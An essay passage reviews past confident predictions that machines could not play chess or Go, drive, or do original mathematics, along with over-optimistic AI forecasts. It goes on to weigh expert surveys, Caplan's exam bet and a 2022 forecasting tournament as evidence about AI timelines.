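In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". This was a fair report on the programs of his day, since a ten-year-old novice had beaten one of them in 1960. Dreyfus did not say that no computer would ever play chess well, although a popular story has it that he did. AI researchers were delighted when an MIT program called MacHack beat him in 1967.

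Dreyfus also had an argument that applied to machines built after 1965. He thought that good players don't search through the possible moves. They focus on the part of the board that matters, guided by a background awareness of the whole position, and he doubted that anyone could program this. A machine that only searched through moves would face far too many. But Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, won mainly by searching, at up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play, but his argument didn't establish a limit on machines, because a machine didn't have to play like a person. Rapaport makes the same objection to Landgrebe and Smith.

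In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. Quoting only that answer misrepresents him, because he added that some programs might beat anyone but "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because chess bored them and they would rather talk about poetry. He labelled this speculation, and based it on his belief that supremely good chess takes a general mind. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong. He had already changed his mind by then, telling the New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought", after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996.

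In an article on Go in the same newspaper two months after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and added that it might take even longer. He had good evidence, since a reasonably intelligent person, he said, could beat every existing program after a few months of learning the game. Another reason for his forecast was that the kind of search that won at chess would not work for Go, where a player typically chooses among 200 or more legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess.

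AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, less than nineteen years later. Hut's premise was sound, because programs that relied on plain search did stay weak. AlphaGo's designers added neural networks that had learned from millions of positions which moves were worth considering. This looks rather like the zeroing in that Dreyfus thought nobody could program. In Clarke's terms, Hut's forecast was a failure of imagination, because the method that worked didn't exist yet.

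### Driving in traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be hard to automate. They described a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic, and wrote that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could reproduce what the driver does. They had an argument to support this intuition. Programmers give computers rules, but people can't state the rules they follow when they turn left, so programmers have nothing to write down.

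Levy and Murnane wrote that putting a driver's knowledge into software was "at present" enormously difficult in all but highly structured situations, though later writers often cite the passage as a claim that computers would never drive. Their assessment was correct in 2004. That March, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered less than eight miles of a course of about 140 miles. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and by 2010 Google was testing cars in ordinary Californian traffic. Engineers got around the missing rules by having software learn much of the task from examples.

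Google's project became Waymo. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets. Waymo calculates from over 270 million driverless miles that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on November 11 California barred them from freeways, because several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year.

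The left turn that was once hard to imagine is now routine, and the cars get into trouble when police or road crews suspend the usual rules. That is close to the exception Levy and Murnane made for unstructured situations. If their prediction meant "never", it was wrong by about 2020, when Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix. But it was a better forecast than many car companies made if it meant that the last few situations would be much harder than the rest.

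### Original mathematics

Ada Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine is probably the most quoted denial of a machine ability. In her notes, which appeared in 1843 although Turing and others date them to 1842, she wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything and had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". She was describing one machine, whose design she knew in detail, and didn't claim that no machine could ever discover a theorem. She wanted to stop readers from forming exaggerated ideas about the Engine, and in the same passage she observed that people tend to overrate a new subject at first and then, in reaction, to undervalue it.

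Eric Holloway, who has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, did claim this in May 2024. He was answering a suggestion that AI could speed up mathematics by testing large numbers of conjectures. His article, Mind Matters' *Will Artificial Intelligence Revolutionize Math?* (2024), gives three reasons for doubt:

1. A good theorem needs real novelty, and no machine can create novelty.
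2. To refute a false conjecture a computer needs only one counterexample, but it may have to search an infinite range to find it. Some problems are also undecidable, like the Halting Problem.
3. Even solvable problems tend to become exponentially harder as they grow.

He concluded that the job of discovering new theorems is "safe forever more" for human mathematicians.

Holloway gives almost no support for his first reason, so it comes closer to a bare feeling than any other denial here. The other two are arguments, but they don't establish his conclusion. Undecidability means that no single method can answer every question of a certain kind, though a machine can still answer particular ones. Human mathematicians face the same infinite ranges and still find things in them.

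In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which held that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart cannot exceed *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. According to Physics World, OpenAI said that the model had used unexpected ideas from algebraic number theory, and the number theorist Arul Shankar said that such models can have "original ingenious ideas".

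By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was, roughly, that if a transformation built from polynomials stretches volumes by the same factor everywhere, then another polynomial transformation can reverse it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone can check the counterexample very quickly, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Holloway had assumed that a computer must search through every possibility to find a counterexample, which Fable evidently did not do.

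The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on November 20, 2026, that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Nobody can yet read it as ordinary mathematics. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

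Holloway's claim of "forever more" held for about two years, but sceptics can still question how much the machines did by themselves. Mind Matters' *Is AI Truly Creative?* (2025) proposed that the ultimate test of creativity would be for an AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, without human guidance. Its author, who thinks creativity is uniquely human, wrote that success would mark "the day skeptics must acknowledge" that AI is creative in the fullest sense. On a strict reading, the Riemann proof doesn't pass, because Alpöge guided the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered it from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

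The unit distance result comes closer, because the model found the disproof itself. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* calls such results fairly low-hanging fruit. Most mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true, so they tried to prove it. An expert in algebraic number theory who tried to refute it would probably have succeeded, but no such expert had a reason to try. The article still counts choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection as forms of creativity. I agree, since we would call both creative in a person.

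Lovelace's wording raises the slightly different question of whether a machine can do anything that people haven't ordered it to do. Anthropic describes an earlier occasion when staff asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but as an unintended by-product it produced a new result about the related zeta function, which nobody had ordered, and volunteered to write it up. A defender of Lovelace could reply that people ordered the training that led to the result, but by that standard students don't originate anything either.

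### A sceptic who put a number on it

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, also doubted in 2025 that AI would soon do first-rate mathematics, but he gave odds. That March he bet the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu $750 to $250 that by 2030 no AI would be able to write papers as good as the best of 2025 on its own, at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Those odds made sense for Litt only if he thought Besiroglu had less than a 25% chance of winning.

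In February 2026, Daniel Litt wrote that he now expected to lose his bet, in a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He thought he had misjudged even the models that already existed, and that this showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content. He conceded in August, more than three years early, although no AI had yet written such a paper. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he explained that the models of 2025 already knew more mathematics than any person. A human who knew that much would have been doing excellent research, so he inferred that the models lacked some necessary abilities. Some of these turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models could make up for them with strengths that no human has.

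Litt's mistake resembles the one about chess because he too assumed that a machine would need what a person needs. But he had given the outcome a probability near 25%, so his penalty under the scoring rule described earlier is about 2 bits. If he had been certain it would never happen, the penalty would have been unlimited. He was also partly right. He says the high-quality work that AI does is still a small part of what mathematicians do.

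Opinion in the field was changing fast in spring 2026. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) still said that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. In May, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quoted the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck as saying that only a year earlier, people had suspected some fundamental obstruction would keep language models from ever going beyond their training data.

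### Caplan's bet

The economist Bryan Caplan, of George Mason University, bets in public against claims he finds exaggerated. By April 2023 he had won all 23 bets that had come due, according to The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), though his opponent in the bet described here credits him with 24. He told the newspaper that he is almost always "betting against drama", because people like to say exciting things and the world usually carries on as before.

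Around the end of 2022, Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics and expected a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans without understanding them. In January 2023 he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that it had scored 31 out of 100, a D. The result strengthened his suspicion that enthusiasts were picking out the best answers.

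Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, offered him a bet. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, sets out the terms:

- By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade it like one of his students.
- The AI gets one attempt at each exam.
- Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A- on at least five of the six. Otherwise Caplan wins $500, which Barnett paid in advance.
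- If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade is unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an older one. The bet is off if more than four exams drop out.

Caplan's reason was the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering", which he put at "at least 95%". He thought that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. His betting record also suggested he would win, since Laplace's rule of succession gives a 96% chance of winning the next bet after 23 wins in a row.

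Three months later, after OpenAI had released GPT-4, a reader gave it the same exam. It scored 73, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." Barnett had graded a separate attempt himself and given it 66, also an A, as he reports in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan first wondered whether the model had been trained on his published answers. He then gave it a new exam for a course he had never taught before, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the highest score in the class, 74 out of 90.

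We can estimate how much the A changed Caplan's mind. He said he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mixture of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As out of six would be 7/64, or 11%. After the A, he gave himself only a 10–15% chance of winning, through luck. Barnett's chance of winning had therefore risen from about 11% to between 85% and 90%, which implies a likelihood ratio between about 45 and 75. Few people change their minds that much over one exam, and Caplan deserves credit for it.

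It is less obvious what Caplan got wrong. His base rate may be fine. If 95% of new technologies disappoint, someone who always bets against them should lose about one bet in twenty, so a first loss after 23 wins is no surprise. According to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), Caplan wrote in 2020 that he would almost surely lose eventually. A reader of *AI Bet!* made the better criticism that someone who applies such a base rate to everything will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world until it is too obvious to ignore.

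Caplan also gave too little weight to the evidence he had about this particular technology. The D made him think of a weak student, while Barnett saw that it meant very fast progress, because ten years earlier a computer usually couldn't have answered the questions coherently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared ChatGPT to a chess-playing horse that people find unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten.

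Caplan did not concede in 2023 and seems not to have done so since, so the bet is apparently still open in December 2026, though he expects to lose it. His official betting record was still perfect when Metaculus opened its collection of his wagers in March 2024.

Caplan changed his mind about AI's performance on exams, but he still didn't expect AI to have dramatic effects soon. His later *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and predicts that it will take decades to have its full effect. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if gross world product in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet is consistent with his view of GPT-4, because a machine can excel at economics exams long before it changes the economy.

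### Promises that machines did not keep

AI enthusiasts have made wrong predictions too. In a 1958 paper, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. They had some grounds for confidence, because the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with Cliff Shaw, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics.

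| Prediction for about 1968 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra; the famous results came in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Arguably in the 1990s, when listeners took a piece by David Cope's program for genuine Bach |
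| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | This has not happened, although many psychologists use computer models |

None of these predictions came true by its date, so people who laughed at them in 1958 were right to doubt the timing. But if they thought computers could never do such things, they were wrong about chess and theorems, and probably about music.

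Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation* (1965), where he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He was predicting human-level AI by 1985, and by a demanding standard, since it includes manual work. He was wrong by more than forty years. He extrapolated from a few early successes, much as the people Turing described generalised from a few simple machines.

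By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council wanted an outside survey of AI, and asked the mathematician James Lighthill to write it. His report, published in 1973, concluded that in no part of AI had the discoveries "produced the major impact that was then promised". He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows and defeats programs that do well on toy examples. He also mentioned that respected scientists had written to him about the prospect of all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s, and of machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000, and he advised readers to compare such forecasts with earlier ones. Funding for AI research in Britain soon shrank to a few universities. Lighthill's doubts proved correct for the next ten years and for both forecast dates. In a televised debate in 1973 he also argued that the general-purpose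 robot was a mirage. He set no time limit on that claim, and it looks much more doubtful today.

Luke Muehlhauser studied past predictions of human-level AI for Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky quotes his summary. The hype seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, but even then people have "commonly exaggerated" what the best-known predictions implied. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier disappointment. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s concerned expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow commercial task. The claim that researchers have been promising human-level AI in twenty years ever since the 1950s is therefore mostly based on the period from 1956 to 1973.

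Misquotation adds to the impression that early AI researchers expected too much. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop predicted only "a significant advance" on at least one of the problems it listed, provided that well-chosen scientists spent a summer working on them together. That claim was ambitious but not absurd, yet people often say that the organisers expected to solve AI in a summer. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, but Minsky maintained that the magazine had misquoted him.

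Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus the most substantive early critic. He guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, but says he can't be confident. Dreyfus's views on timing held up well, whether or not his argument about chess did.

### Moravec's paradox

Those who underestimated machines and those who overestimated them often both assumed that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Hofstadter thought chess was so difficult that a program that had mastered it would have mastered everything else. Simon saw computers prove theorems, which few people can do, and expected that within twenty years they would also do the jobs that anyone can do.

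The roboticist Hans Moravec stated the opposite in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and their brains have evolved large, efficient machinery for both. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we do it slowly and badly with machinery that evolved for other purposes.

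If Moravec is right, how difficult a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. A man doing long division notices every step and finds it exhausting, but a pocket calculator can do the same calculation with very little circuitry. When he picks a cup out of a crowded sink, he notices almost nothing, because most of the processing in his brain is unconscious. Someone who judges by introspection what a machine could do will therefore overestimate the difficulty of division and underestimate the difficulty of picking up the cup.

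Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it feels to people, but it is a poor guide to what machines will do next. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested it. A test would have to compare how hard a representative set of tasks is for people and for machines. AI researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both or hopeless for both, so the tasks they discuss are those where people and machines differ. Any pattern among those tasks may reflect only what researchers find interesting.

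Later events also fit the paradox only partly. Software became very good at recognising objects in photographs during the 2010s, well before it could prove a famous theorem, although seeing is an ancient and effortless ability and so should have been harder to automate. Conversation is also effortless, which suggests that it should be hard for machines, but it is recent in evolutionary terms, which on Moravec's explanation suggests that it should be easier. Levy and Murnane's choice of a left turn was in the spirit of the paradox. Waymo's cars were carrying paying passengers without a driver before ChatGPT existed, whereas anyone who relied on that reasoning would have expected machines to take over much intellectual work before they could drive in a city.

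Another explanation is that robots lack training data. The roboticist Ken Goldberg points out that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have no comparable record of how hands move. On this account, robots are clumsy with cups because people happened to record far more text than hand movements, and the clumsiness could end quickly if someone collected the data. Williams raises a similar possibility about the Riemann proof, that the ability behind it may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. We might then have machines that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding, a combination few people would have predicted by intuition.

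### What the cases can prove

An essay in Boston Review describes an argument that has circulated among mathematicians: people said AI could never solve Go, and it did; Go and mathematics are both games, so AI will solve mathematics too. The conclusion has held up well so far, but the argument is very weak, because the same reasoning would apply to almost any activity, including raising children. The failed denial about Go is evidence about how reliable the people who make such denials are, but it is little evidence about whether AI can do any other task.

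Even as evidence about those people, the cases have the same weakness as Clarke's collection. Writers picked them because the predictions failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such predictions fail. They do show that a strong sense of impossibility is not reliable enough to settle what machines can do, since able and well-informed people had that sense about chess, Go and mathematics and were wrong.

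Collecting more quotations wouldn't fix this, because of how people phrase their denials. A claim that machines will never do something, such as Smith's prediction about poker, can be proved false at any time but can never be proved true. If we counted only the "never" claims that events have settled, all of them would be false, even if people were nearly always right to say "never". Enthusiasts' predictions can be confirmed, but they can fail only if they include a deadline, so the promises that people remember as broken are ones like "within twenty years" rather than "some day".

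The cases are also a poor sample of judgments based only on a feeling of implausibility, because nearly everyone here had a reason. Dreyfus had a theory of how people play chess, Hut had watched weak programs, and Caplan had a base rate. People who publish a denial usually feel obliged to support it, and those who simply find thinking machines absurd leave few records. Unsupported denials are probably no more accurate than supported ones, but this list doesn't show how much less accurate they are.

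Bets are better evidence than quotations because the bettors fix the terms before anyone knows the outcome. The test in *Is AI Truly Creative?* has some of the same merit, since the paper named the Riemann hypothesis fifteen months before the proof. But two bets and one test are very few, and we hear more about sceptics who lose to a machine than about those who win. To measure how often the feeling is wrong, someone would have to record many dated denials as people make them, note which ones rest only on a feeling, and score them all when the dates arrive.

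## Expert judgement and the lessons of surprise

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted a date for human-level AI that was more than forty years too early. Expertise improves only some kinds of judgement, so a person who distrusts her own sense of what machines can do needs to know whether it improves forecasts of human-level AI before she relies on AI researchers instead.

### Nurses, traders and AI researchers

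The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to this problem from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitive judgements went wrong. Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often excellent. They expected to disagree, but in 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, settled on the same two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

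1. The environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen.
2. The expert has had a lot of practice at learning those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns met both conditions, because infection has real early signs and the nurses had seen many babies and soon found out which of them were ill. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A stock trader may have just as much practice, but it helps him little, because if there were a public sign that a share was about to rise, the price would already reflect it.

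Kahneman and Klein take their definition of skilled intuition from Simon, who called it "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". People can recognise only what resembles something they have met before. Nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, so nobody can have learned what the world looks like ten years beforehand. Forecasters also lack the feedback that skilled intuition requires, because someone who names a date thirty years away finds out only once, thirty years later, whether the forecast was right. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasting as close to hopeless for similar reasons. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

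Computing is probably more regular than politics. The success of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers would be very hard to explain if computing had no regularities to learn. But they forecast many separate inventions, and human-level AI is a single event.

An AI researcher can meet both conditions for one judgement and neither for another. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule in most professions. An auditor, for example, may be very good with unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud. A researcher who senses that a training run is going wrong has perhaps watched hundreds of runs and learned within days how each turned out. She has no such experience to support her sense that human-level AI is forty years away.

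She can't tell the two hunches apart by how they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. He and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy. It often reflects how consistent the evidence is, so weak but repetitive evidence can make people very confident. Turing blamed people's disbelief on a lifetime among simple machines, which is repetitive evidence of this kind.

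### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The forecasting record is about as poor as we would expect from this analysis. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They found no sign that the dates were converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'. Over a third of all the dates were 15 to 25 years after the forecaster made the prediction.

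Equal spread doesn't prove that the experts were as inaccurate as everyone else, since one group could be scattered around the right date and the other around a wrong one. But the spread does set a minimum for the error. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. Whatever the date turns out to be,

typical error² = spread² + (average prediction − true date)²,

where the typical error is the root-mean-square error and the spread is the standard deviation. Even if the experts' average turned out to be exactly right, their typical error would be 26 years. If the average were ten years out, it would be 28. This doesn't depend on whether the enthusiasts or the doubters are closer to the truth.

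The database isn't a fair sample of expert opinion, because it contains only people who chose to publish a prediction. Muehlhauser's history suggests that most experts after 1973 preferred not to. Those who did may have been unusually confident, and a survey of the rest might have produced an even wider spread of dates.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked whom a sensible person should have believed in the early years of the field. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were well qualified. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, Nathaniel Rochester had designed an important IBM computer, and they and their colleagues knew from experience what computers could do. But Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and often for the right reasons, such as how badly programs would handle ambiguous language. The organisers' expertise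 came from problems like calculation and logic, where they had succeeded, and they had no comparable practice with language.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that most outside predictions are wrong, and that little in 1965 marked Dreyfus's out as an exception. His case therefore doesn't show that outsiders make better forecasters. Dreyfus also went too far when he suggested that digital computers might already be near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that everyone be less certain. The experts of 1965 could at least have allowed that Dreyfus might be right and watched to see whether the pattern he described, of early success followed by disappointment, continued.

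Armstrong and colleagues also found that forecasters' models tend to be better than the forecasters. Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 relied mainly on extending trends in computing, and nine volunteers judged 42% of them true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific claims. A review that Kurzweil commissioned scored 102 out of 108 as correct, and a forecaster who marks himself that generously doesn't get the feedback that builds skill.

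They distinguish problems that yield to steady effort from problems that need a new idea, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters can often predict when the first kind will be solved, but hardly anyone can do this for the second.

### One survey and two dates

Surveys avoid the bias towards people who like publishing predictions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences responded to the latest edition, in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. A median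 of 2054 allows for an earlier date, but few of the researchers can have thought 2026 likely.

The survey asks about human-level AI in two ways. AI Impacts asks some participants when unaided machines will be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when, for any occupation, people could build machines to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. The two questions sound almost the same. These are the dates by which the researchers gave an even chance, in the two editions before the newest:

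| Edition | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The chance that machines can do every occupation by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance that they can do every task. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance to every task by 2047. For every occupation, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A straight line between those two points gives about 15% by 2047, compared with the 50% they gave to nearly the same event.

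Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. The participants may also have interpreted the questions differently. "Every task" perhaps brings to mind things one might test in a laboratory, while "every occupation" suggests surgeons, priests and childminders, whom people might not want to replace even if they could. Kahneman and Klein describe how people often unconsciously replace a difficult question with an easier one and find it hard to notice that they have done so. Something similar may have happened here, with each wording suggesting a different easier question.

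Turning thousands of survey answers into one date also takes judgement. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) describes how an analyst fits a smooth curve to the few points each participant gave and then combines the curves. Each step has several defensible methods. When Adamczewski gave the task and occupation answers equal weight, the median researcher put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 20%. A quarter of the researchers put it below 1%, and another quarter above 60%.

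The headlines "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" and "experts expect it in the next century" come from the same survey, so the first is weak support for an enthusiast and the second is equally weak support for a doubter. Changing the wording of the question moved the 2023 date by 69 years, whereas the answer about tasks moved by only 13 years over a year that included the release of ChatGPT. Someone who finds human-level AI implausible can't claim that experts as a group agree with her, though many of them evidently do.

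### The tournament of 2022

Researchers can check short-term forecasts much sooner. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The timing was unlucky for participants forecasting AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament ended.

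Four of the settled questions were about what AI systems would achieve. Three of these were about scores on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

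| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| All four, multiplied together | about 1 in 32,000 | about 1 in 500 |

The last row appears to count heavily against the superforecasters. On the logarithmic score described earlier, their total penalty is 15 bits and the experts' is 9. If someone had started with equal credence in the two groups' views of AI, the four results would seem to favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1, leaving her more than 98% sure that it was the better one.

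But multiplying probabilities works only for independent events, and these four all depended heavily on how quickly language models improved. Suppose a forecaster gives each outcome a 10% chance because she thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, which would cause all four. The chance of all four is then 10%, not the 1 in 10,000 that multiplying would give. If they all happen, she should count them as a single surprise about the rate of progress.

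All four outcomes together can't be more likely than the least likely of them, so at the opposite extreme the superforecasters' figure would be 2.3%, or 1 in 43, and the experts' would be 8.6%, or 1 in 12. The results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1, and the person who began undecided should be about 79% sure of the experts' view. The right answer lies in between, because the abilities overlap but a model can be good at reading and bad at algebra. The numbers in the last row are not any participant's actual opinion, because nobody asked for a joint forecast and the percentages are group averages.

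Even on the mildest interpretation, the superforecasters, who have an excellent record on other subjects, gave an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance. They didn't rule it out, and events with that probability should happen about one time in 43. But they underestimated AI progress in all four of their misses.

### Hydrogen and the status quo

The results on the other questions are evidence against a general lesson that technology moves faster than people expect, because both groups expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

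The experts therefore expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. People who work on a technology may be more hopeful about it. If so, the AI experts may have done better in the tournament more because their optimism happened to be justified than because they had any special insight into AI. Across all the questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

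Individual forecasters, however skilled, failed to outperform two mechanical rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's report that simple formulas tend to outdo people in unpredictable environments, mainly because formulas are more consistent. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

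A doubter can fairly cite the no-change rule, which did well and is close to what Caplan means by betting against drama. But the rule does well on average because most dramatic events don't happen, and it fails whenever one does. On the Olympiad question, it would have predicted no gold medal. Someone who applies it to every question will have a very good record overall but will be wrong about AI for as long as AI keeps changing.

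The tournament results offer even less support for relying on a first impression. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse than the participants, and their typical score would have been at about the third percentile of the tournament.

Short-range accuracy was no guide to whose long-range views to trust, either. The participants who did best on the settled questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than those who did worst. One question that will be settled in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that human-level AI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

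### Being surprised in one direction

A good reasoner will often be surprised, but she shouldn't expect to be surprised in a particular direction. If a woman gives human-level AI by 2035 a 20% chance, and feels sure that next year's models will impress her enough to raise this to 30%, she already has reason to say 30% today. Her present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Rushing used the same rule to show that if failing a test counts against a machine, passing must count in its favour.

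The rule allows for some lopsided patterns. Suppose she thinks there is a 4% chance of news that would raise her estimate from 20% to 60%. If the news doesn't come, she should lower her estimate slightly, to about 18%. In most years it will drift down a little, and once in a long while it will jump. She would have done nothing wrong, though a friend might think her careless after seeing only the jump, or stubborn after seeing only the drift.

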